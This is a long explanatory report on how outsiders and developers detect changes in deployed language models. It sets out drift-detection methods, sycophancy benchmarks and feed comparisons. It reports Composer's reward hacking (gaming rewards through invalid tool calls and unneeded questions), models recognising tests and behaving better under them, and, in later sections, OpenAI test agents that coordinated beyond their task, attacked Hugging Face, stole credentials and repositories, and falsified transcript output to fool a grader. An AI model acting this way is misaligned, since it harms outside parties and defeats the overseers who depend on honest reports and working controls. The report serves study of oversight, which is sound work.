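Reward hacking is behaviour that raises a model's reward without achieving what the reward was meant to encourage. Jackson and colleagues describe two examples in Composer.

Composer uses tools to do things like read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the model had made an invalid tool call. Because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward, training favoured invalid calls on tasks where Composer was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how the company noticed the problem.

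In the second example, Composer could avoid penalties for bad edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad edit scores −1 and a question scores 0. If an edit has a 40% chance of being good, editing scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so asking a question scores better. Nothing in the reward corrected for asking too often, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't intervened. Staff caught the problem by monitoring that share and changed the reward to stabilise it.

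The same calculation was useful in Tab, where Cursor wanted the model to make no suggestion when the user was unlikely to accept one. In Composer, it meant that users who had asked for work got a question instead.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training exposes reward hacking better than simulated training does, provided that the reward captures what users want. Real users object when they don't get what they need, so each attempt at reward hacking becomes a bug report. GPT-4o's update shows how the condition can fail, since users rewarded answers that OpenAI later withdrew. Cursor found Composer's excess of questions because it was already tracking how often Composer made edits, and a fault in something it did not track could have lasted much longer.

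The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant to show how this could affect safety. When the assistant refuses a request, some users push back, most of them for legitimate reasons. A model that learns from their satisfaction gradually refuses less, even if nobody intends it to, and the results of the safety test done before release no longer apply to the model in use. Cursor's checks before each release might catch such a change, but CursorBench is the only test that Jackson and colleagues name.

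#### Limits of the method

Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that Cursor can't create a model from scratch by training on users' reactions. People have to find a model good enough to use before their reactions can improve it. Simulated training also provides more information per task, because the model can try the same task 16 or 128 times but gets only one attempt with a real user. Live training also exposes customers to the model's mistakes, which in simulation waste computing time.

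Cursor is trying to shorten the cycle, but Cassano expects to lengthen it again later. As Composer takes on longer tasks, users will give feedback less often, so coding tools may not face the same pressure as feeds to update every few minutes.

Cursor gives new version names to larger changes, while the updates it makes every few hours have no names. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, which Cursor published in May 2026, explains that Composer 2.5 starts from the same openly available model as Composer 2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, with much more training on top.

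### How far live learning had spread by December 2026

Cursor's two products are the clearest public cases of language models whose weights change continually in response to live users. Other claims are weaker. Cognition, which owns the rival code editor Windsurf, says it uses product feedback to guide separate training runs, which is closer to the usual cycle. *RL in Real Life*, an essay from the venture capital firm Greylock, says both Cursor and Cognition tune code suggestions in real time. *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a blog post from the retailer Basenor, describes weekly updates to Grok based on real use, but a company can release weekly updates without learning from live users.

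Large general-purpose chatbots still appeared to follow the usual cycle. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January 2026 that continual learning, in which a model keeps updating its behaviour on new information, was not yet used at scale in the most advanced models. In July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Musk's SpaceXAI had acquired Cursor and trained its new model, Grok 4.5, alongside it. The acquisition gives a major developer a team with experience of live updating, but it isn't evidence that Grok learns this way.

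Changes to memory and prompts have spread faster than changes to weights. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 startups whose main business involves products that learn from use. It finds that systems can already save useful memories, revise their own instructions and test the changes, usually with a person's approval. Companies are slower to let weights change routinely because they worry about privacy, bad or malicious feedback, models losing abilities, and whether they could reverse a mistake. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that researchers now largely treat continual learning as managing the text a model is given.

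#### Research on changing weights

A basic obstacle to updating a model is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what the model already knew. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes Google's Titans design, which tries to avoid this by keeping the main model frozen and updating only the weights of a small memory module during use.

Other experiments test parts of the process. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a loop in which a model learns from its experience in use, then is redeployed to collect better experience. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) ran two rounds of such learning on a small model, and the model's scores rose after each. A program simulated the users, so the experiment could not show how real people would respond to the changed model.

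*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) treats its title question as undecided. The researchers taught models invented facts, then applied 20 to 100 further updates. Models trained on a bare statement of a fact could recite it but not use it well. Training on varied restatements cut the gap between reciting and using facts from 27.4 points to 5.4.

The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a preprint that researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other universities posted on 16 November. They gave a model access to its own weights and to graded answers to maths problems, with the usual training tools switched off. Its best edit raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves. Every session started from the original weights, so the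 gains did not accumulate. The Rio Times found no independent replication.

#### Predictions

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" during 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had argued in 2025 that it would remain a major obstacle for years, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also thought in January that a solution was still far off. Gradient Flow guesses that weight updates will first become common where usage is heavy, the work is valuable and the feedback is clear. Programming meets all three conditions, and its feedback is clear because code either runs or fails and programmers either keep it or rewrite it. OpenAI says people increasingly ask ChatGPT for personal advice, but there is no comparably quick way to test whether that advice was good.

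## How can outsiders tell that a language model has changed?

OpenAI and Anthropic could trace the faults in GPT-4o and Claude Code because they had the weights, prompts and logs. Outsiders see only the model's outputs, so they usually ask the same questions at different times and compare the results, as in the repeated audits of YouTube and TikTok.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known early attempt to detect such changes was by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They sent the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. In one task they asked whether a number was prime. Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months*, wrote in Fortune that ChatGPT had gone from solving a simple maths problem correctly 98% of the time to 2%.

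Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%. According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023), the two researchers found that the March version almost always guessed prime and the June version almost always guessed composite. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the decline disappeared. In their view, neither version was working out the answer, and only the guess had changed.

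Chen and colleagues then repeated the test with 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June GPT-4 called about 99% of the numbers composite, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account of that version. Their account of the March version fits less well, because a model that nearly always guessed "prime" would have scored about 50% on the balanced set rather than 84.0%. Chen and colleagues also read eight of the March version's answers in full and found the reasoning mostly sound and seven of the conclusions right.

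The prompt told both versions to think step by step. The March version did so and wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote about four, only enough for a yes or no. Without the instruction, the March version scored 59.6%, about 24 points lower than with it. The June version scored 51% either way because it did not follow the instruction.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor's reply in AI as Normal Technology, separates capability from behaviour. A model may be able to do something and still not do it in response to a particular prompt. In a later talk, they said they had found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability, though users needed slightly different prompts to bring it out. This is a fair objection to the headlines, but a company whose software kept sending the old prompt would still have got worse results. James Zou, one of the researchers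 behind the original comparison, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were improving or declining.

The comparison was also easier than real monitoring would be, because OpenAI served the March and June versions side by side as separate snapshots. The researchers therefore knew there were two versions and could test both. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse and suspected that users were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. He thought the lack of release notes might be the more important issue.

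*ChatLog* (2023) came closer to continuous monitoring by testing ChatGPT repeatedly that year. ChatGPT's score on a reading-comprehension test fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. Its score on an emotion-recognition test rose from 24.90% in June to 28.88% in July, then fell to 25.10% in September. Most of the change happened between March and April and between June and July, which suggests that OpenAI replaced the model at those times. But running whole benchmarks repeatedly is expensive. A later project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

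### Reading the probabilities behind an answer

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a much cheaper test that needs only one token of output. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some providers will return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, usually for the top 5 to 20 tokens. If the probability of the most likely token falls from 90% to 85%, a user will probably see the same reply, but the log probability moves from −0.11 to −0.16.

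These numbers also fluctuate when nothing has changed, because each request shares a machine with other people's requests and may go to different hardware. A monitor therefore can't just check whether today's numbers equal yesterday's. The method has six steps:

1. Send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output.
2. Record the log probabilities that come with that token.
3. Repeat this until there are enough readings from an earlier and a later period.
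4. Average each token's log probability within each period. If a token is missing from a reading, use the lowest value in that reading, since the true value can't be higher.
5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average those differences. Call the result S.
6. Pool all the readings, relabel them "earlier" and "later" at random many times, and recalculate S each time.

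For illustration, suppose the provider returns three tokens:

| Token | Earlier average | Later average | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.12 | −0.16 | 0.04 |
| B | −2.50 | −2.30 | 0.20 |
| C | −4.00 | −4.30 | 0.30 |

S is (0.04 + 0.20 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.18. If the model has not changed, the labels are arbitrary, and random relabelling should often produce an S this large. If only 3 of 1,000 relabellings do, the p-value is 0.003 and the monitor concludes that the two periods differ.

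To measure accuracy, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five open-weight models, models whose weights anyone can download. They trained some copies further, deleted part of the weights in others and added random noise to the remaining copies. Then they compared their method with two others. One compares scores on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, and the other compares the wording of answers to 25 prompts. AUC here is the chance that a method gives a higher reading for an altered copy than for an unaltered one.

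| Method | AUC | Cost of a year's hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Wording of answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The difference in accuracy between the first two is uncertain because their plausible ranges overlap (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944), but the difference in cost is clear. The $0.14 pays for one request an hour at GPT-4.1's prices, so a test with ten readings from each period needs 20 hours of data. Even so, the method could usually detect a single step of further training on one example. It was much worse at detecting LoRA training, which adds a small set of new weights and changes the model far less.

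### What 189 endpoints showed

An endpoint is an address at which a provider serves a particular model to other people's software. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. With some 1.7 million readings, a 5% significance threshold could have produced about 85,000 false alarms, so they used a stricter rule than in the laboratory. They compared each set of 24 readings with the previous 24 and reported a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

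By this rule there were 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure ran 37 of the endpoints but had only three of the changes, none of them at OpenAI. One of the unchanged OpenAI endpoints was a GPT-4o snapshot dated August 2024, which the company appears to have kept fixed as promised. The other seven companies had about four times as many changes per year of monitoring as these three. A company that hosts an open-weight model can compress the weights or run them on different software, even though users can download the original and know exactly what it should be.

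Nobody has confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The count is probably too low because the rule compares one day with the next. If a provider moved traffic to a new model over several weeks, each day's difference might be too small to report.

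Many endpoints can't be tested this way because they don't return log probabilities. Of the 710 that responded on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, only 164 (23%) returned them. The test can also stop working on an endpoint. On 24 September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which made the one-token test impossible there, although it still worked through OpenAI's own API. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the test prompt and return old values, though it would risk a scandal if anyone noticed.

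### Testing without probabilities

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's output text. It relies on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among likely tokens. At a temperature of zero the model takes the most likely token, so it should give the same first token every time it receives the same prompt. But if two tokens are almost exactly tied, tiny rounding differences decide which one it chooses, so the same prompt sometimes produces one and sometimes the other.

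Chauvin and colleagues use the term "border inputs" for prompts where the model's two highest-scoring tokens are tied. These prompts are useful because almost any change to the weights breaks the tie. If both tokens score 5.00000 and an update moves one of them to 5.001, the model will choose that one nearly every time. If the scores were 5 and 3, the same update would change nothing that a user could see.

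The monitor first finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that give more than one answer. It then samples each of them 50 times as a reference. A routine check sends five border inputs three times each and compares the answers with the reference. The check needs several prompts because a model that hasn't changed can still give the same answer three times by chance. If two tokens are equally likely, this happens a quarter of the time for one prompt (2 × ½³), but only about once in 1,000 checks for all five (¼⁵).

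In laboratory tests, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. At the same cost, the next-best method that uses only text reached 0.61, and it needed $67 to reach 0.88. The researchers also found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models.

Researchers monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. A program that requested the old model by name would have received answers from the larger one.

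The method can miss faults that affect only some requests. Chauvin and colleagues cite an Anthropic infrastructure bug in 2025 that degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. In the field, they report a change when the answers differ from the reference by at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 (same mix of answers) to 1 (no overlap). If 16% of requests go to a faulty copy, the mix can shift by at most 0.16, and detecting that would take many more samples. The first token is also unavailable to the monitor when a model hides its reasoning, as two of the endpoints did.

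### An alarm does not identify a harm

A test that reacts to one step of training also reacts to changes that no user would care about. In one of the 37 cases, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, and Chauvin and colleagues think the provider probably made a superficial change to how it converts tokens into text. Neither of their methods can distinguish a new model from new hardware. The researchers consider this acceptable because any systematic change can affect someone's results and providers should disclose it.

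That is reasonable for a researcher who wants to reproduce an experiment, but a regulator or a parent would want to know what the change did. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 would probably have set off an alarm, but so would the other major updates OpenAI made to that model that year, and the alarms would have looked alike. The letter "x" gives a model nothing to agree or disagree with, so to learn whether a model flatters people more than it used to, someone has to hold conversations with it and judge its answers.

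### The same model name in August and October

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's models with an adapted version of SpiralBench, a benchmark in which one language model plays a trusting user who is open to strange ideas and another responds. Each 20-turn conversation began with a prompt on a topic such as vaccine conspiracies, secret signals in everyday noise or a feeling of controlling lifts by thought. Graders counted instances of four harmful behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four helpful ones (pushing back, calming the conversation, redirecting it and suggesting outside help), and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

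SpiralBench tested "gpt-5-chat-latest" in mid-August 2025, shortly after its launch. Kirgis and colleagues tested the model under the same name in early October and compared the results on the 14 prompts that both runs shared. Harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one in August, but in October helpful behaviour was ahead by a similar order of magnitude.

GPT-4o, also tested on both occasions, scored roughly the same each time. This comparison is the strongest part of the design, because a change in the simulated user or the grading should have moved GPT-4o's scores too. A GPT-5 snapshot fixed in August 2025 graded both sets of conversations, so an update to the grader can't explain the reversal.

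The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. When two research assistants graded the October conversations, helpful behaviour was ahead by 2.6 to 1. No human graded the August run, and each run had only 14 conversations. The graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.52 on the overall scores.

OpenAI's documentation says that the name "gpt-5-chat-latest" "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT", so developers who use it should expect the model behind it to change. But anyone who relies on an old test can be misled. In this case, a safety report from August would have made the model look much worse than it was by October. The two tests also can't show when the model changed between August and October, or whether it changed in one update or several.

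Some differences between models appear only over several turns of conversation. ChatGPT-4o suggested seeking help most often around the fourth turn and less often after that, while ChatGPT-5 did so more often as the conversation went on. One research assistant noted that GPT-4o calmed a user for several turns and then, after about the seventh, began to escalate rapidly. A repeated test that asked only one question at a time would miss any change in this pattern.

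### Why the API may not show what users get

Outside researchers mostly test models through the API, because a program can send it thousands of requests, but most people use the app. Kirgis and colleagues compared the two by having research assistants paste the simulated user's messages into the ChatGPT website and copy back the answers. The figures below show the average strength of harmful and helpful behaviour per turn, as rated by the human graders.

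| Model and interface | Harmful | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT website | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| ChatGPT-5, ChatGPT website | 2.26 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o looked much worse through the API than on the website, while ChatGPT-5 looked slightly better through the API, though that difference is small enough to be chance. Researchers therefore can't estimate what app users receive by adjusting API results by a fixed amount.

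The website and the API can differ even if both use the same underlying model. OpenAI may vary the system prompt, the numerical precision, the tools, the output filters and the final stages of training. It has also said that it may move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a model that reasons for longer, and Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that this happens in the API. Product changes can also be absent from the API, as with the Claude Code faults of 2026. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats, which exclude memory, so even their website results don't cover users whose chatbot draws on months of earlier conversations.

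Testing through the app is slow, which limits how often anyone can repeat it. Each of the 28 website conversations took 20 rounds of copying, pasting and grading by hand. Kirgis and colleagues have only API results for August, so they can't say whether the website's behaviour reversed as well.

### How small a shift can a behavioural test detect?

The change in ChatGPT-5 was so large that a rough test was enough to show it. Most changes are smaller, and when a test shows no change, it may have been too weak to detect one. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (18 October 2026), Kaplan tries to measure that weakness. "Disposition" here means a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting being shut down.

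Kaplan, who teaches computer science at Stanford, wrote 30 questions about whether a model would seek more resources or access than its task needed, and 30 about whether it would accept human oversight. Each question had six paraphrases. He added 35 harmful requests from an existing benchmark. A second model classified the answers, and he calculated how much the share of aligned answers rose or fell after a change.

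He first ran each model against itself. The true difference is then zero, so whatever the test reports is noise. On the questions about self-interest, the 95% range wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, which is what chance would produce. From the noise he calculated the smallest shift that the test would detect 80% of the time:

smallest detectable shift = 2.8 × standard error

For the self-interest questions, the smallest detectable shift was about 3 percentage points in the best case, a model that gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points in models whose answers varied more. For harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points, so a model could begin complying with one more dangerous request in ten and the change would probably go undetected. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a 5-point shift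 in compliance with harmful requests would take roughly 170 to 760 questions instead of 35.

Changes in rare behaviour are even harder to detect. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. The rule of thumb that platforms use to size A/B tests gives nearly the same number.

Kaplan then created shifts of known strength by training two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He tested Qwen with and without reasoning before it answered. The table gives the fall in aligned answers about self-interest, in percentage points, compared with the same model trained only on correct medical advice.

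| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

At 75%, a tester who left reasoning on would have found nothing, although the same weights had shifted by 30 points with reasoning off. In another run, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the shift at 75% from 21 points to 5. A provider may therefore expose little of such a change by shortening a model's reasoning, but could expose most of it by switching reasoning off. The model's behaviour could then worsen without any new training, and someone who had monitored only the default setting would not know that the tendency was already there.

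Kaplan also measured internal activity associated with traits such as power-seeking. These readings moved steadily with the share of harmful training data, even when reasoning hid the effect in the models' answers. But training on correct medical advice alone moved Qwen's power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful answers then did, without making its behaviour worse. So even someone with full access to a model can detect a change without knowing whether it is harmful. Kaplan could isolate the harmful part only by comparing the model with a copy given the same training on harmless data, and outsiders can't make such a copy of a commercial model.

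An average over many traits can also hide a harmful change. In a preliminary run covering seven dimensions of behaviour, the overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the score for self-interest fell by about 18. Kaplan chose self-interest for further study because its score had changed, and when he retested it with new questions, the fall was smaller, at 12 points.

The paper argues that the classifying model need not be more capable than the model being tested, because its errors cancel out if it makes the same ones before and after. This holds only while the classifier stays fixed, and Pinterest keeps testing its labelling model because of the same concern.

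Kaplan did not test closed models or providers' updates, and the 3-point resolution may be hard to reach in those cases. In his experiments, readings of one unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between servers, and an outsider can't choose which server answers.

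## Where does the comparison between feeds and language models hold, and where does it fail?

Outsiders can now detect many changes in a language model for less than a dollar a year. It is less certain that anyone will notice when a change is harmful. One reason for optimism is that people have faced this problem before with feeds. The argument from precedent runs as follows:

- Platforms changed their feeds constantly in response to users' behaviour.
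- Staff and outside researchers found the harms with known methods, and the companies corrected some of them.
- Language models change in similar ways.
- Similar methods will therefore find the harms of language models.

Platforms changed their feeds constantly, but the best-documented harms came from particular decisions, such as Facebook's new value formula in 2018, or from a software fault, as when Facebook's system for demoting posts failed in 2021. In none of these cases was a harm traced to retraining alone. Feeds are therefore least useful as a precedent for updates like those Cursor makes to its Composer model several times a day, in which nobody decides what the new weights will do.

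The claim that known methods found the harms has a selection problem, because nobody knows what share of the harms those methods missed. Correction was also slow. Facebook took more than two years to undo the main faults of its 2018 change. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who think society can manage AI much as it managed earlier technologies, treat social media as a bad example. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they write that attributing harm to social media is "extremely hard" and that the research is still contested.

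Language models change in some of the same ways as feeds, but concluding that the same monitoring methods suit both also requires assuming that their harms are similar. Holdouts, prevalence estimates and repeated audits work best on harms that are frequent and spread across many people, in a system that behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it. Language models can cause harms of that kind, but also other kinds.

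| | Feeds | Language models | Easier to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What tuning rewards | Clicks, comments, time spent | Ratings, accepted edits, test scores | Neither |
| Effect of one change | Often too small to detect | Often too small to detect | Neither |
| Who holds the full records | The platform | The developer | Neither |
| Repeating a test | The stock of posts has changed | The same prompt works on any day | Language models |
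| Old versions | Gone within days | Some stay available as snapshots | Language models |
| Who else sees the output | Publishers, followers, tracking firms | Usually only the user | Feeds |
| Form of the output | An order of existing posts | New text, code and actions | Feeds |
| Recognising a test | No sign that ranking models do | Many models can | Feeds |
| Worst result of one run | One bad feed | Damage to outside systems | Feeds |

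### What the two have in common

Feeds and language models both learn from measures that are easy to collect but only roughly match what people want. Facebook counted hostile comments as conversation, OpenAI rewarded answers that got a thumbs-up, and Composer learned to ask questions to avoid a penalty for bad code.

Another example comes from a report that OpenAI published in August 2026, after its agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original and copied it. The copy earned a high reward, so training reinforced the copying.

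After the attack, OpenAI searched millions of past runs with better tools and found that cheating had increased over the training runs that led to it. OpenAI gives no figures, and most of the cheating was fairly ordinary, such as finding answers on public websites. But a gradual rise like this is as hard to notice as the slow decline of a feed, and only the company held the records that showed it.

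### Why language models can be easier to check

An outsider can send a language model the same prompt in June and in December. Both tests of OpenAI's "gpt-5-chat-latest" could start from identical prompts, whereas an influx of new videos about vaccines complicated the repeated audit of YouTube by Tomlein and colleagues.

This advantage shrinks when a chatbot searches the web or uses memories of earlier chats, because its answers then depend on text that changes. Snapshots also don't show what most people get from the app.

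A developer can also rerun a model under different conditions. After the attack, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during a cybersecurity evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. Facebook's engineers spent five months on a fault that came and went, and they would have struggled to replay a bad week under different conditions.

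Many language models also write out their reasoning before they act, which gives investigators evidence that ranking models don't produce. OpenAI reports that its models' reasoning was highly explicit about attempts to deceive a grader.

### Private conversations and new text

Publishers and political parties noticed Facebook's 2018 change because it affected their own posts, and NewsWhip could count angry reactions because they were public. Chatbots have no such observers. If a model slowly becomes more willing to confirm a user's suspicions about her family, only she and the developer could notice, and she may like the change. The closest parallel on social media is harassment in Instagram's private messages.

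Grading is also harder for language models. Auditing a feed means labeling videos that already exist, and later teams can reuse those labels, as Tomlein and colleagues did. A language model writes a new answer each time, so each repeated audit needs new grading.

### Models that recognise a test

A ranking model predicts a bot's next response from the bot's behaviour, much as it would for a person, although the platform may ban the account. A language model, however, reads the test, which may contain clues that it is a test. If the model then behaves better than usual, the test measures only its behaviour under testing.

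Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They asked each model to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They worded the question in up to five ways and scored each transcript by the share of answers that classified it as a test. The AUC, here the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89.

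The newest model scored highest in each family of commercial models. For OpenAI's models, for example, the AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.80 to 0.83. This suggests that recognition improves as models do, but the differences could have other causes. Anthropic's rise from 0.76 to 0.89 may partly reflect model size, since it compares the small Haiku model with larger ones. The test transcripts were also mostly chats, many of them short questions and answers, while the real ones included many coding sessions. Part of a model's score could therefore come from telling short chats apart from coding sessions.

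The measurement also depends on choices unrelated to the model being tested. Questions that worked well for one model could do little better than guessing for another. Every model rated real transcripts written by Claude as more like real use than those written by other companies' models. In one experiment, which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. A developer that changed its sample of real conversations between two releases could therefore report a change in awareness that had not happened.

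Li and colleagues measured models' ability to recognise a test when asked, but a model with that ability may not consider the question in the middle of a task. There is evidence that some models do. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicions of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. Counting such remarks gives only a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. They also cite experiments in which altering the internal activity associated with this awareness changed behaviour relevant to safety.

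For anyone tracking change over time, the main danger is a false improvement. Suppose a model behaves badly in 10% of certain situations in real use, but always behaves well when it recognises a test. Then:

measured rate = 10% × (1 − share of tests recognised)

If the next version recognises 80% of tests instead of 50%, the measured rate falls from 5% to 2%, while users see no improvement. A test can also overstate the rate. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave worse in a test if it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

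### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can break into a program through one specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work separately and without open internet access. ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30 to 40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

The evaluation organisation METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to exchange messages and that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test.

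#### Why the usual methods would have missed it

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so an average over all of them would have barely shown how serious the minority's actions were. During the attack, from 11 to 13 July, agents obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, and a standard two-week A/B test would have finished long afterward.

Testing agents one at a time would not have shown the problem either. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined the attack. They acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task, but messages from other agents led them to take part. Experiments on feeds similarly miss how publishers respond.

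Some agents also falsified output in their transcripts. They expected a grader to read the transcripts for signs of cheating, although OpenAI had not set up such a check. METR found falsified output in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. These were small, obvious trial attempts, but METR could not rule out others. Facebook's data for researchers was sometimes wrong, but nothing suggests that its ranking models altered records to pass a test.

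METR's team had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They left much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were analysing. The motive is also in some doubt, since METR concluded that the attackers were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI emphasises a search for solutions to the tasks. METR did not investigate whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, so its findings can't show whether such behaviour was becoming more common.

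#### The warnings

OpenAI had several warnings, as Facebook had with its 2018 ranking change. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software repository. OpenAI took the repository offline and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

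Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. AI helped Hugging Face detect the intrusion, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). But safety restrictions on leading models blocked some of the company's analysis, so it had to switch to another model.

OpenAI had about six weeks to act between the internal team's first observation and the attack. Facebook took far longer to correct its ranking, but its late corrections could still improve what users saw the next day, whereas OpenAI's response on 20 July could not undo the theft.

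#### How much the incident shows

OpenAI describes the attack as an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. It also says its normal safeguards would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. METR did not check these claims. The incident happened during a test, so it is not direct evidence of how ChatGPT's behaviour changes between releases.

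Average behaviour is probably the wrong thing to monitor for some harms. Suppose a model attempts a serious intrusion in one in 1,000 runs under test conditions, and a hundred times less often, in one in 100,000 runs, under normal conditions. Ten million normal runs would still produce about 100 attempts. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 runs without an attempt (3 divided by the rate). After each change to the model, the tester could no longer assume that the earlier runs applied.

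### Whether gradual change leads to correction

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best case that the comparison fails. They argue that organisations adopt technology slowly when errors are costly, that a system must perform reliably in less important work before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions, and that failures lead to redesign.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples show faults that appeared in real use after testing had missed them. A tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Microsoft's Bing chatbot "Sydney" behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers had apparently not expected people to have. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o fits this pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider deception by models an engineering problem, and note that testers can examine a model's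 internals and use AI to help detect it.

The Hugging Face attack complicates this argument, because the harm occurred in a test that was supposed to reveal such problems safely. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the process still worked, since OpenAI shut down the research model before any customer used it, but an outside company had already been harmed.

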